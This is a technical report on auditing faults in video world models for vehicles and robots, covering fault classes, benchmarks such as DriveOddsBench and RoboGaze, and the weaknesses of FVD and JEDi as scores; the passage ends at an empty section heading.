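# Measuring faults in the futures that video world models predict for vehicles and robots

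## World models and what can go wrong in their predictions

A video world model is a learned model that takes a vehicle's or robot's current camera images, usually with an action the machine might take, and generates video of what happens next. Engineers use these videos to choose between actions, to train other models, and to test driving or manipulation software before it controls a real machine. The older tool for this work is the physics simulator, in which people specify the objects, their shapes and the laws of motion. Mei, Yin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robotic Video World Models* that physics simulators need expensive hand-prepared objects and handle cloth and other soft objects badly. A world model avoids both problems by learning from recorded footage how scenes tend to change, but it has no built-in rule to guarantee that a car in one frame will still exist in the next.

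*From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a physics simulator, which solves for the next state of the world, from a world model, which samples a likely next image from the patterns in its training data. The faults it lists follow from this difference: objects appear or vanish without cause, geometry drifts, and the same action has different consequences at different times. In this report, a fault is any departure of a predicted future from what it should show.

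### What goes in and what comes out

Baraldi, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Challenge of World Models for Embodied AI Agents*, define a world model by its inputs and outputs: the current observation and a condition go in, and predicted observations over a short time come out. Conditioning means everything the model receives before it generates, such as past frames, text, actions, maps or boxes marking where objects are. Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interactive Video World Modeling*, write one step of the process as

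$$o_{t+1} \sim p(o_{t+1} \mid H_t, a_t, c_t)$$

where $H_t$ is the history so far, $a_t$ the current action, $c_t$ any further condition such as text, and $o_{t+1}$ the next observation. The symbol $\sim$ means "drawn at random from". One future generated from one starting point is a rollout.

Mittal, Mousakhan and colleagues (2026) built Orbis 2, a world model for driving, at the University of Freiburg. Its inputs are frames from a front camera and a planned path for the ego vehicle, the vehicle carrying the camera. A coarse network forecasts the rough layout of the scene half a second ahead, and a detailed network fills in the five frames that lead up to it. The path enters only the coarse network, so a steering command can affect the finished frames only through the coarse forecast. The group trained both networks on 5,890 hours of driving video, then taught the model to follow paths on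 500 hours for which motion sensors had recorded the car's movement.

A world model for a robot has much the same inputs and outputs as one for a vehicle. Given a camera view of a mug on a table and a sequence of arm motions from an engineer, the model generates video of the arm moving and the mug responding. The technical report *Cosmos 3* (2026) describes how NVIDIA's own family of models encodes these motions. If $T_t$ is the position and orientation of the end of the arm at step $t$, the action is the change since the previous step, $\Delta T_t = T_{t-1}^{-1}T_t$, together with a number for how far open the gripper is. For a car, the action is only the vehicle's movement. The robot's action does not include how hard the gripper squeezes, so the model has to rely on patterns in its training footage to predict whether the mug slips.

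### Why errors build up, and why one start has many futures

Most current systems generate frames by diffusion. In training, engineers mix a real frame $x$ with random noise $\epsilon$ and teach a network to undo the mixing. Orbis 2 uses a close relative called flow matching, with the mixture $x^{\tau} = (1-\tau)x + \tau\epsilon$, which is a clean frame at $\tau = 0$ and pure noise at $\tau = 1$. The network receives this mixture and the earlier frames, and estimates $\epsilon - x$, the direction from the frame towards the noise. To generate a frame, the program starts from fresh noise and follows the estimated direction backwards in small steps to reach a clean frame. Since the starting noise is random, the same camera frames and the same path give a different future on each run. Some of this variety is useful because a pedestrian at the kerb may step out or wait, and a model that only predicted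 waiting would miss the other case. But nothing limits the variation to things that are uncertain, so another run can also add or remove a parked van.

Longer videos need a second mechanism, autoregressive generation, in which each new frame depends on frames the model has already produced. *GeoSCope* (2026) describes how Orbis 2's predecessor does this: it denoises one new frame, adds it to the context, drops the oldest frame and repeats. Problems arise because the usual training scheme, teacher forcing, always uses real footage as context, whereas in a rollout the context is increasingly the model's own output. Orbis 2's detailed network takes five frames of context and generates five, at ten frames a second, so after the first half-second its context contains no real frames. The coarse network replaces one of its five context frames every half-second and loses the last real one after two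 and a half seconds. From then on, if the model has drawn a car a metre too far away, it bases later frames on that error, with no new camera image to correct it.

Mittal and colleagues measured successive four-second windows of long rollouts on turning scenes and found that a model's video can start well but degrade quickly. One remedy is to add noise to the context frames during training, so that the network learns to handle damaged input. The Freiburg group did this but found that teacher forcing gave steadier rollouts, so they finished training the coarse network on clean frames. That result suggests that the mismatch between training and rollout inputs isn't the whole explanation for drift.

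Some video models avoid the loop by generating all their frames at once, but someone must then supply the whole sequence of actions beforehand. This is called open loop. In closed loop, a policy, the program that chooses the vehicle's or robot's actions, receives each predicted frame and picks the next action, which conditions the next frame. Small errors can do more damage in closed loop. If the model draws a lane marking slightly too far left, the policy steers left to follow it, and the next frame starts from a car that is already off course. The easiest check is to replay a human driver's recorded actions and compare the prediction with the real video, but this fails in closed loop once the policy does something the driver didn't do, because no real video shows what would have happened.

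A rollout can be sharp, steady and full of plausible traffic and still be wrong for the scene and the action, for instance if the command was a left turn and the video shows the vehicle driving straight on. Mittal and colleagues tested for this by altering the recorded path, scaling the speed and the rate of turn. The altered path can't be inferred from the earlier frames, so a model can only get it right by responding to the command. A correct prediction can also differ from what actually happened. If a pedestrian could have waited or crossed, either future is acceptable as long as it doesn't contradict the evidence in the starting frames or the commanded motion.

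### What a wrong future costs

*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) groups the uses of predictions in decision-making into planning, learning from imagined experience, and evaluation. The most harmful errors differ between these uses, so no single score is adequate for all three.

In planning, a program generates a future for each candidate action, scores the futures and carries out the action with the best score. Wang and colleagues describe a hypothetical robot approaching an obstacle hidden from its camera. If the model's internal state loses the obstacle's location, the predicted path appears clear, the planner selects it, and a delay in execution may leave too little time to stop. If the robot were a car and the obstacle a pedestrian behind a parked van, the same error could lead the car to hit the pedestrian. Missing a pedestrian is usually worse than predicting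 one who isn't there, though needless hard braking can also cause a crash.

Planning also makes rare misses more likely to affect what the vehicle does, because the search favours actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. Suppose a planner compares fifty ways of driving on, all of which would hit a pedestrian, and each predicted rollout has an independent 1% chance of losing the pedestrian. The chance that at least one of the fifty looks clear is $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or about 40%, and a planner that rewards progress will then pick one that does.

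Prediction faults are harder to notice when a world model's output is used as training data. NVIDIA gives synthetic data as a near-term use of Cosmos 3, and Mei and colleagues note its appeal for robotics, where expert demonstrations are very expensive to collect. In driving, engineers can condition a model on boxes that mark where each road user should be, then reuse the boxes as labels for the finished video. The labels are right only if the model drew what the boxes specified. If it draws a cyclist where there is no box, an object detector trained on that frame learns to treat a visible cyclist as background. One such frame in a million hardly matters, but if the model makes this error consistently with cyclists at dusk, the detector will tend to miss real cyclists at dusk and the car won't brake for them. The vehicle may not contain the world model at all, so investigators would have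 to trace the failure back through the training set.

When a company tests a policy inside a world model, the most worrying error is a false pass, in which the policy succeeds in simulation but would fail in reality. Waymo (2026), the robotaxi company, says its world model can replay a situation in which its driving software yielded, to test whether it could safely have driven more confidently. If a model used this way shows an oncoming car moving slower than it really would have, the simulated drive could end without contact, leading engineers to conclude that yielding was unnecessary and release a bolder policy to the whole fleet. Robot tests can produce the same error if the gripper closes on air and the simulated mug rises anyway. A false failure mostly wastes engineers' time. According to Wang and colleagues, the value of such tests depends on whether the model is sufficiently independent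 of the policy and whether the simulated conditions cover those of real use. Independence is easy to lose, because a model and a policy that learned from the same footage may both lack the same rare events.

### Current systems and who can run them

Two of the main current systems are publicly available to download. NVIDIA released the code and weights of Cosmos 3, along with synthetic datasets and an evaluation benchmark, under the OpenMDW-1.1 licence. The Freiburg group provides code, a demonstration and trained checkpoints for Orbis 2, which is small by current standards, with about 1.07 billion parameters.

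The driving companies share their world models less openly. Waymo adapted its model from Genie 3, a general-purpose system from Google DeepMind, and extended it to generate lidar (laser range measurements) as well as camera images. Its announcement describes a tool for Waymo's own engineers and offers no outside access. Waymo concedes that the longer a simulation runs, the harder it is to keep its quality stable. The British company Wayve launched GAIA-3, which has 15 billion parameters, in December 2025, according to MarkLines' *Wayve, UK, launches GAIA-3, to evaluate and validate autonomous driving AI safely*. GAIA-3 appears to be closed too, though the trade magazine ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reports that Wayve is working with the University of Warwick on a government-funded project to validate such models for safety evaluation. The magazine also reports early studies in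 which GAIA-3 tests closely mirrored real driving and rejections of synthetic tests fell fivefold. The fivefold figure seems to reflect how many generated tests were usable, not whether a pass in simulation predicts a pass on the road.

Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026) announced Google DeepMind's newest model in *Genie 4* on 27 October 2026. Developers have been able to use it as a hosted service since 19 November, when Google published *Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API* (2026). Gangwar (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move like real life*, reported that it keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, double the limit of Genie 3, and that longer sessions can still show visual inconsistencies. According to Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page, users can control the model through language, for example to move the camera or change the weather. For an auditor,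 such instructions are less precise than a path in metres, so whether the model followed them is more open to dispute.

Independent researchers can examine the open models as closely as they like, but the public mostly has to rely on what Waymo and Wayve say about the models they use to test real vehicles.

### The steps of an audit

Baraldi and colleagues audited several models by generating futures, inspecting them and sorting the faults into categories. The work has five steps, from choosing scenes to drawing a conclusion.

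1. Choose scenes. A set of empty motorways can't reveal a missed pedestrian, so this choice limits what the audit can find before anyone has generated a frame.
2. Generate. The auditor fixes the conditioning, records it, and runs each start several times, since one rollout is one draw from many.
3. Read the video. Someone or something has to turn pixels back into facts such as where the cyclist was and whether the gripper touched the mug. World models seldom supply these facts themselves: of the 163 implementation papers surveyed in *From Generation to Simulation*, only 6 expose a way to query the state of objects or physical parameters while the model runs. An error in the reading can pass for a fault in the model, or hide one.
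4. Score. The auditor compares those facts with the real outcome, the commanded action or the laws of physics, and turns the comparison into a number.
5. Infer. A fault rate on the chosen scenes has to support some claim about scenes nobody tested, and about a planner, a detector or a policy that will act on the predictions.

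## Collecting predictions and classifying their faults

Before scoring any predictions, an auditor has to choose which models to run, which scenes to start from, what conditioning to supply, how many rollouts to draw, what length and resolution the clips should have, and whether to discard any. Some of these choices can shift a score by as much as the gap between two competing models.

### Which models, and which scenes

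Driving audits mostly start from recorded drives, because a recording supplies both the starting frames and a real continuation to compare with. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes nuScenes, which has 1,000 scenes lasting 5.5 hours in total, as the dominant test set for driving world models. According to *VehDyn* (2026), the other driving benchmarks also rely mainly on real recordings. So little ordinary traffic won't contain many near misses, so a low fault rate on nuScenes mostly reflects how a model handles uneventful driving. Testing on nuScenes also favours models trained on other nuScenes scenes, because the test frames will closely resemble their training data.

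Searching for dangerous scenes can introduce its own bias. If an auditor collects only clips in which the car ahead brakes hard within six seconds, that car brakes in every clip, although in many similar situations it would have driven on. Even a perfect world model would then seem to predict too little braking. *DriveOddsBench* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by choosing scenes only on what had happened up to the starting moment. It uses 200 scenes from Argoverse 2, another set of recorded drives, with no more than one scene from each drive. The scenes fall into five overlapping families: a moving vehicle ahead, a braking or stopped one, a vehicle in the next lane, oncoming traffic, and the ego vehicle at a junction.

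For *RoboGaze* (2026), a benchmark of 914 generated robot videos, researchers at VinUniversity and partner institutions sampled the starting conditions before viewing any output, so they couldn't favour scenes where the models fail. They also balanced clip length within each source. The recordings of two-armed robots were the longest, so without this step, faults caused by length could have been attributed to the second arm. The 914 clips use only 194 different instructions, so the researchers grouped clips with the same starting condition when calculating uncertainty.

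Models need to be chosen with the same care. *RoboGaze* notes that three of its five generators build on NVIDIA's Cosmos family. If all three make the same mistake, the results may count one design's weakness three times.

### Conditioning, repeats and clip format

World models accept different inputs, which makes them hard to compare fairly. Some driving models take a sequence of bird's-eye-view layouts that mark where the road users will be, so they only have to draw a future they were given, while a model that starts from camera frames alone has to predict how the road users will move. In *DriveOddsBench*, every model could use up to two seconds of front-camera video. Vista received only the last frame, which doesn't show how fast the car ahead is moving. Two other models also received the ego vehicle's past positions. Liu and colleagues ran all the models on the same scenes and marked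 these differences beside the results, which is probably the best option without retraining the models.

The number of rollouts determines which faults an auditor is likely to see. If a model loses a pedestrian in 5% of its rollouts from some scene, a single rollout will usually look fine, while sixteen will show the fault at least once with probability $1 - 0.95^{16}$, or about 56%. But extra rollouts can't replace extra scenes. With $n$ scenes and $K$ rollouts from each, the uncertainty in an average score $\bar{s}$ is

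$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{scene}}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{nK}$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{scene}}$ is the variance between scenes and $\sigma^2_{\text{run}}$ the variance between rollouts from the same scene. Raising $K$ shrinks only the second term. *DriveOddsBench* has sixteen rollouts from each of 200 scenes for eleven models, which makes 35,200 clips, but for any one model there are still only 200 independent situations. The team fixed the random seed for every rollout, so that nobody could quietly rerun a bad one.

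Clip length can bias a score in either direction. Errors build up over a rollout, so a model should score better on short clips. But a judge that looks at a fixed number of frames sees a smaller share of a long clip. In *RoboGaze*, sampling sixteen evenly spaced frames missed 68% of the faults that people had marked in the long videos.

Resolution also affects which faults an auditor can see. *A Comprehensive Survey on World Models for Embodied AI* (2025) lists nuScenes generators in a single table, but their frames range from 128 × 192 pixels to 576 × 1024, a 24-fold difference in area. A pedestrian 50 pixels tall in the largest frames would be about 11 pixels tall in the smallest, where it's difficult to tell whether the legs bend correctly or even whether the shape is a pedestrian. An auditor can cut all clips to the same duration and shrink them to the same size before scoring, but will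 then miss faults that show up only later or in finer detail.

### Discarding clips

Discarding bad clips is the easiest way to make a model look better than it is. In *Are AI-Generated Driving Videos Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xiang, Rastogi and Zhang (2025) generated 50 five-second driving clips with each of three text-to-video models (Pika, Sora and Veo 3). They then applied an automatic filter, which keeps roughly half of clips at the setting they chose. Filtering raised the average score from VideoScore, a separate automatic scorer with a maximum of 4, by 0.24 to 0.28 points.

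This kind of filtering makes sense for training data. When Xiang and colleagues added unfiltered clips to KITTI, a set of real driving images, an object detector's average precision fell from 42.0 to 39.4, whereas adding filtered clips raised it to 44.5. But a score on filtered clips measures the generator and the filter together. A planner that uses the generator without the filter will also act on clips that the auditor would have rejected.

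*RoboGaze* rejected a clip only if the file was damaged or the video didn't show the specified scene, robot and task. An annotator judged whether the scene, robot and task matched from the instruction and the first frame alone. The paper kept videos in which objects teleport or the gripper melts because it studies those faults. One batch of 254 clips predates this rule and had already gone through a quality screen, so the paper reports results for each generator separately.

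Clips can also drop out of the analysis less visibly, when the measuring software fails to read them. In *DriveOddsBench*, 98.3% of cases were usable for Orbis 2 but only 35.4% for another driving model, VaViM. The missing cases are probably not a random sample.

### From hand-picked failures to an audit

In *World Models* (2024), a paper mostly from Huawei researchers, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues collected examples of failure without scoring them. One clip from the video generator DriveDreamer contained a plausible-looking but meaningless road marking, and in another, a red car and a silver one vanished from a car park between consecutive frames. Two traffic generators, which output top-down diagrams rather than video, placed vehicles off the road or made one grossly violate traffic rules. The group also searched for starting positions likely to cause trouble in a simulated merge at a T-junction,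 then tested two copies of a driving agent called MILE there. The cars collided after 3.2 seconds.

Zeng and colleagues concluded that current models fell short of even minimum safety requirements. Their examples show that such faults occur but not how often, since anyone who searches for bad clips will find some in almost any generator.

In an October 2025 audit, Baraldi and colleagues ran six generators on common sets of scenes and scored the results. Several of the researchers had also worked on the earlier paper. Panacea, Vista and MagicDriveDiT are driving models, Cosmos and Open-Sora Plan are general-purpose, and This&That is for robot arms. The first five generated driving clips from scenes in the nuScenes validation set. This&That generated 100 scenes from Bridge-v2, a collection of robot-arm recordings. When a model needed text, the group had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini write a caption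 from the first frame. The method is of more lasting interest than the scores, which are a poor guide to current systems because all six models date from 2024 or the very start of 2025, and this Cosmos is an early relative of Cosmos 3.

After inspecting the clips, the group defined five classes of fault:

- Visual quality covers clarity, shape and colour. In a MagicDriveDiT clip, a truck has an odd shape.
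- Temporal consistency means that each object keeps its identity from frame to frame, and also between cameras, and that the scene doesn't simply freeze. In an Open-Sora Plan clip, a blue car abruptly appears from behind a truck.
- Traffic adherence applies only to driving, and means that road users obey the rules unless the prompt asks otherwise. In a Cosmos clip, a truck crosses the road while the signals show an inconsistent sequence of red and green.
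- Physical conformity means smooth motion, gravity, and believable results when things collide. In a Vista clip, a car suddenly changes the direction it is facing, and a frame later some traffic lights float in the air.
- Condition consistency means that the video matches what the model received. The group told This&That to take a red object out of a pot and put it on the left burner. The arm put only the lid on the burner, and the red object wasn't in the pot at all.

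Some of these examples are ambiguous. A car that emerges from behind a truck may have been there all along, so the blue car is a fault only if the truck couldn't have hidden it. The *RoboGaze* codebook addresses this with an exclusion rule for each type of fault. For instance, an annotator may not mark an object as vanished if something passing in front of it could explain its absence.

Traffic adherence has a deeper problem because real drivers break rules. A model that never predicts a car running a red light would score well on this class, but it would leave a planner that relies on it unprepared for one of the events the planner most must anticipate.

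### What the scores can support

Two automatic scorers produced the results on a scale from 1 to 4. VideoScore, a vision-language model fine-tuned to imitate human ratings of generated video, scored visual quality, temporal consistency and condition consistency. Qwen-72B, a general vision-language model given a similar prompt, scored physical conformity and traffic adherence. The table also includes each model's clip length and frame size, as Baraldi and colleagues list them.

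| Model | Frames | Pixels | Visual quality | Temporal consistency | Condition consistency | Physical conformity | Traffic adherence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MagicDriveDiT | 129 | 848 × 1600 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| Panacea | 8 | 256 × 512 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| Cosmos | 120 | 704 × 1280 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| This&That | 25 | 256 × 384 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 3.0 | – | 2.5 |
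| Open-Sora Plan | 93 | 352 × 640 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Vista | 25 | 576 × 1024 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 3.1 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 2.3 |

The averages span only 0.4 points, and the paper gives no error bars. The gap between the top two models is smaller than it looks. The columns average to 2.66 for MagicDriveDiT and 2.62 for Panacea, so rounding in the columns could reverse their order. The filter that Xiang and colleagues tried changed VideoScore by about a quarter of a point, enough to move a model from near the bottom of this table to near the top.

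Most of the ranking also comes from one scorer. Panacea, Vista and Open-Sora Plan have the same total, 7.4, across the three VideoScore columns, so Panacea's lead of 0.3 over Vista comes entirely from Qwen-72B, which was not specially trained for scoring. The group calls human annotation the most reliable method.

The condition consistency scores hardly distinguish the six models, since all fall between 3.0 and 3.2. It seems more likely that the measure is too blunt than that all six follow their conditions about equally well. VideoScore checks only whether the video matches a text, which for driving was a description of the first frame. A clip that keeps showing roughly the same street will match that description, whatever the vehicles do. The review describes Vista as starting from video frames, yet Vista scores 3.1, the same as Cosmos and Open-Sora Plan, which take text. The definition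 of the class also includes boxes, layouts and trajectories, but these scores don't measure whether a model followed them.

Baraldi and colleagues suggest that shorter clips should score better because errors have less time to spread, and they cite Panacea with its eight frames. But the rest of the table doesn't fit this pattern well, since MagicDriveDiT has the longest clips and the best average, while Vista comes last with 25 frames. They attribute MagicDriveDiT's result to its extra conditioning and different architecture. That could well be right, but Panacea also receives bird's-eye-view layouts, so conditioning, rather than length, could explain both top scores. Because the six models differ in conditioning, length, resolution and architecture all at once, there's no way to tell which of these is responsible. A cleaner test would run one model on the same scenes with and without the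 layouts, and score the first eight frames separately from the whole clip.

The paper interprets an average below 3 as a gap between current models and realistic video, which would score 4. Scoring real nuScenes clips the same way would have been a useful check. If real footage scored only 3.2, the gap would be much smaller than it appears.

The paper also scores robot policies such as Octo and RT-1-X as "world models for control". These policies output actions rather than predicted futures, so their results do not measure faults in predicted futures.

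### Other ways to divide up faults

Later work splits the faults differently, usually because it is meant for a different use. Xiang and colleagues use six types, three of which (temporal instability, physical inaccuracy and nonsensical objects) roughly match the audit's first, second and fourth classes. The other three divide failures of traffic adherence by whether the fault lies with another road user, the road and its signs, or the ego vehicle. This is an improvement for driving, since an unlit traffic light and a car sliding sideways need different fixes. But none of the six types covers conditioning, so a video that ignores a steering command could be counted as faultless.

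DrivingGen, a driving benchmark summarised in Liu and colleagues' survey of interactive world models, groups its measures into distribution, quality, temporal consistency and trajectory alignment. Distribution describes a whole set of clips, so a fault label on a single clip cannot record it. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) sorts risks by the part of the machine an attacker might target. This suits security work, but it provides no category for a car that vanishes from a predicted video when no one has attacked the model.

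More detailed classes can be harder to apply consistently. *RoboGaze* divides six broad classes into thirty types, and its senior annotators agreed more often on the broad class than on the exact type. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.68 for the classes and 0.58 for the types.

A single mistake can also produce several faults. If a model removes a shelf, the boxes on it may float, then jump, then change shape, and an auditor who counts every fault will get a higher total than one who counts only the original mistake. *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future* (2026) records all the visible errors and then marks one as the earliest primary failure. Motion without a cause and wrong responses to contact are each among the three most frequent visible errors for eight of the nine models.

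Some faults appear only when an auditor compares two clips. *What-If World* (2026) describes tests in which models generate pairs of videos from different instructions, for example with and without an order to accelerate. Each video may look fine by itself even though the two don't differ where they should. In 63.9% of the 1,940 action failures in such pairs, the automatic judge detected no difference between the videos.

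A score's name may also be misleading. *Toward Physically Consistent Driving Video World Models under Challenging Trajectories* (2026) reports a "physical plausibility" score that averages four measures: whether objects keep their shape, whether they pass through one another, frame quality, and temporal quality. A model could therefore improve its physics score just by producing better-looking frames.

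### Which faults bear on harm

Wang and colleagues, in their review of world-model safety, propose a test that separates errors that matter from errors that merely look bad. They call an error decision-critical if it changes a safety-relevant choice. In simplified notation:

$$\mathrm{DCE} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } R_{\text{test}} \neq R_{\text{ref}} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $R_{\text{ref}}$ is a list of the safety-relevant facts that follow from a reference model's predictions, such as which plans are feasible, which are safest and how small the safety margin gets. $R_{\text{test}}$ is the same list for the model under test, given the same current state and plans. The lists will normally match if a predicted car turns from blue to green, but probably not if the car disappears from the lane ahead.

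The test is hard to run because it needs a trustworthy reference and its result depends on the planner and how far ahead it plans, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. But informally applying it to the audit's five classes shows that each contains both harmless and dangerous errors. Of the cases below, the floating lights and the turning car come from the Vista clip, and the rest are illustrations.

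| Fault class | Mainly appearance | Could change a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Visual quality | Warped bodywork on a parked truck | A pedestrian too blurred to recognise |
| Temporal consistency | A car changes colour | A car vanishes from the lane ahead |
| Traffic adherence | A distant car parks where it shouldn't | An oncoming car stays on the wrong side of the road |
| Physical conformity | Traffic lights float beside the road | A nearby car suddenly faces another way |
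| Condition consistency | The sky is grey although the caption called it blue | The ego vehicle drives straight on after a command to turn left |

Visual quality faults are the most likely to affect only appearance, at least for planning. They matter more in training data, because a detector can learn from the warped truck. Condition consistency faults are the most likely to cause harm when the condition is an action, since a planner would then judge one manoeuvre by the consequences of another. The audit measured condition consistency only for text, where faults matter less. For the three classes in between, the affected object and its distance from the machine's path are more informative than the class label. Recording both for each fault would at least let an auditor count vanished cars in the lane ahead separately from changes of colour.

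For robots, Mei and colleagues distinguish physical safety (avoiding collisions) from semantic safety (avoiding what common sense recognises as dangerous, such as tossing a sharp object at someone). They consider both underexplored in work on video models. If a model showed a thrown knife bouncing harmlessly off a person, the error would fall under physical conformity, the same class as the floating traffic lights. *RoboGaze* grades severity from 1 to 5 by how badly a fault spoils the visible task, and explicitly excludes safety.

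Some dangerous errors fall outside all five classes. In one *DriveOddsBench* scene, which Liu and colleagues picked to illustrate the problem, the vehicle ahead braked in reality but not in any of the sixteen futures that Orbis 2 generated. Each clip could be sharp, steady, lawful and physically sound, so an auditor who inspected them one at a time might find no faults.

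## Scores computed from image features and recovered geometry

Fréchet video distance (FVD), one of the most widely used scores for generated video, compares a whole set of generated clips with a set of real ones. Such a comparison could in principle reveal that something is missing from the generated clips, such as cars that brake. FVD needs no raters or labels, and new driving papers such as *ReactDrive* (2026) still report it. But because of how it summarises each set, a low FVD doesn't show that a model predicts dangerous events as often as it should.

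### The distance between two sets of clips

Suppose a program reduces each clip to a single number. The real clips have mean $\mu_r$ and standard deviation $\sigma_r$, and the generated clips have $\mu_g$ and $\sigma_g$. Treat both sets as normal distributions, and imagine moving the real values until they have the same distribution as the generated ones. The cost of a plan is the average squared distance that the values move, and the Fréchet distance is the lowest possible cost. The cheapest plan keeps the values in order and sends each real value $x$ to

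$$T(x) = \mu_g + \frac{\sigma_g}{\sigma_r}(x - \mu_r)$$

so a clip one standard deviation above the real mean ends up one standard deviation above the generated mean. The value moves by

$$x - T(x) = (\mu_r - \mu_g) + \left(1 - \frac{\sigma_g}{\sigma_r}\right)(x - \mu_r)$$

Squaring this and averaging over all $x$ removes the cross term, because $x - \mu_r$ averages zero, and leaves

$$\mathrm{FD} = (\mu_r - \mu_g)^2 + (\sigma_r - \sigma_g)^2$$

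Real video features consist of hundreds of numbers per clip, so the means become vectors and the spreads become covariance matrices $\Sigma_r$ and $\Sigma_g$, which also record how the features vary together. Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, give the general form, in which Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix:

$$\mathrm{FD} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_r) + \mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_g) - 2\,\mathrm{Tr}(C)$$

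Here $C$ is the matrix square root of $\Sigma_r^{1/2}\,\Sigma_g\,\Sigma_r^{1/2}$. For a single feature, $C$ equals $\sigma_r\sigma_g$. If the features are uncorrelated in both sets, the general formula equals the one-number formula summed over the features.

To compute FVD, an auditor shrinks every clip, typically to 224 × 224 pixels, and feeds it to I3D, a network trained to recognise human actions in the Kinetics-400 video collection. For each clip, even one of a motorway, I3D outputs 400 numbers that measure how strongly the clip resembles each of 400 human actions. The auditor then calculates the means and covariances of these numbers for the real set and the generated set, and applies the formula.

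### Why missing collisions barely change the score

An ideal feature for a safety audit would equal 1 in every clip that contains a collision and 0 in every other clip. If 1% of the real clips contain a collision, this feature has mean 0.01 and variance 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. If a model never predicts a collision, the feature has mean and variance zero in its clips, so the Fréchet distance between the real and predicted values is 0.01² + 0.0099 = 0.01.

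Suppose a second model gets every collision right, but a harmless quirk in its colours adds 0.3 to the feature in all clips. The spread stays the same and the mean moves by 0.3, so the penalty is 0.3² = 0.09, nine times the penalty for losing every collision.

The distance also doesn't depend on which scenes contain the collisions. If a model predicted crashes at the right overall rate of 1%, but only in scenes that really ended safely, the misplaced crashes would add nothing to the distance. I3D has no collision feature, so in practice a missing collision affects FVD only through the changes a crash makes to the 400 action scores.

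### Appearance counts for more than motion

Ge, Mahapatra and colleagues (2024), in *On the Content Bias in Fréchet Video Distance*, tested how much FVD depends on motion by distorting real videos in two ways. In one set, they distorted every frame of a clip identically, so objects looked warped but moved smoothly. In the other, they applied a new distortion of the same strength to each frame, so the picture flickered and wobbled. A score based on single frames differed by no more than about 1% between the two sets. FVD was higher for the wobbling set, but only by 14% to 18% on four of the six datasets and by 4% on faces; on time-lapse skies it was 36% higher.

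They then removed all motion by repeating the first frame of each generated clip sixteen times, and chose 2,048 of these frozen clips from 16,384 candidates to make FVD as low as possible. This selection cut the score by 32% to 55%. For one model trained on time-lapse skies, the chosen frozen clips scored 126.3, while its ordinary moving clips scored 125.6. Skies are an easy case because little moves in them, and none of these experiments used driving footage. Still, the results give good reason to doubt that FVD would reliably distinguish a car that brakes from one that doesn't.

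Ge and colleagues trace the bias to I3D's training. A network can recognise "playing saxophone" from the saxophone alone, without learning how the player moves. Their alternative, content-debiased FVD (CD-FVD), keeps FVD's formula but takes its features from VideoMAE-v2, a network trained to fill in hidden parts of unlabelled videos. With those features, choosing among frozen clips lowered the score by only 5% to 13%.

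Lee and Kim's method helps to explain the difference. For any direction $w$ in feature space, they calculate how much of the cost comes from movement along it:

$$\mathrm{FD}(w) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(w^{\top}(x - T(x))\right)^2\right]$$

These contributions add up to the full distance over any complete set of perpendicular directions. When Lee and Kim calculated them for the flickering clips, directions linked to appearance accounted for more of the I3D distance than directions linked to flicker, while flicker accounted for more of the VideoMAE-v2 distance. An auditor could use the same calculation to check whether one driving model beats another on FVD mainly because of something like brightness.

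### A different formula, and the number of clips

Luo, Favero and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond FVD*, object to FVD's formula as well as its features. They tested I3D features from eleven datasets, including two of driving, and for all eleven rejected the formula's assumption that the features are normally distributed. They found that slightly blurring the test videos improved FVD from 64.7 to 60.4.

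FVD also needs a lot of clips because it estimates a covariance matrix, which has 80,200 separate entries for 400 features. On two datasets of human activity, FVD took 4,350 and 4,700 clips to settle within 5% of its value at 5,000 clips. Smaller samples tend to inflate the distance, so FVDs from sets of different sizes aren't comparable.

Luo and colleagues' replacement, JEDi, uses features from V-JEPA, a network that learned to predict hidden parts of a video in an abstract form rather than pixel by pixel. It compares the sets by maximum mean discrepancy:

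$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are features of two real clips, $y$ and $y'$ are features of two generated ones, and the function $k$ measures similarity. If both sets come from the same distribution, a clip resembles the other set as much as its own, and the terms cancel. The JEDi score stabilized after 700 to 800 clips and worsened with every increase in blur. When the group fine-tuned a video generator on driving footage, JEDi improved at every measured checkpoint, in line with the visible quality, but FVD did not.

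But JEDi doesn't solve the collision problem. Its similarity function is a polynomial. If that polynomial is $k(x,y) = (1+xy)^3$, for instance, removing every collision in the earlier example raises the score by 0.0007, while shifting all values by 0.3 raises it by about 0.30, more than 400 times as much. Collisions have so little effect because MMD depends on squared differences between averages, and an event in 1% of clips barely changes an average.

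Sample sizes are often far too small. *Ctrl-Crash* (2025), which presents a model for generating car crashes, calculates FVD and JEDi from 200 generated videos and their 200 real counterparts. Because crash footage is scarce, both scores are least reliable for crash clips, which matter most. In *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) accept FVD and its successors only as a check that a model can generate a coherent world at all. Of the two driving models they tested, the one with better visual scores followed actions less well.

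### Comparing paths instead of pictures

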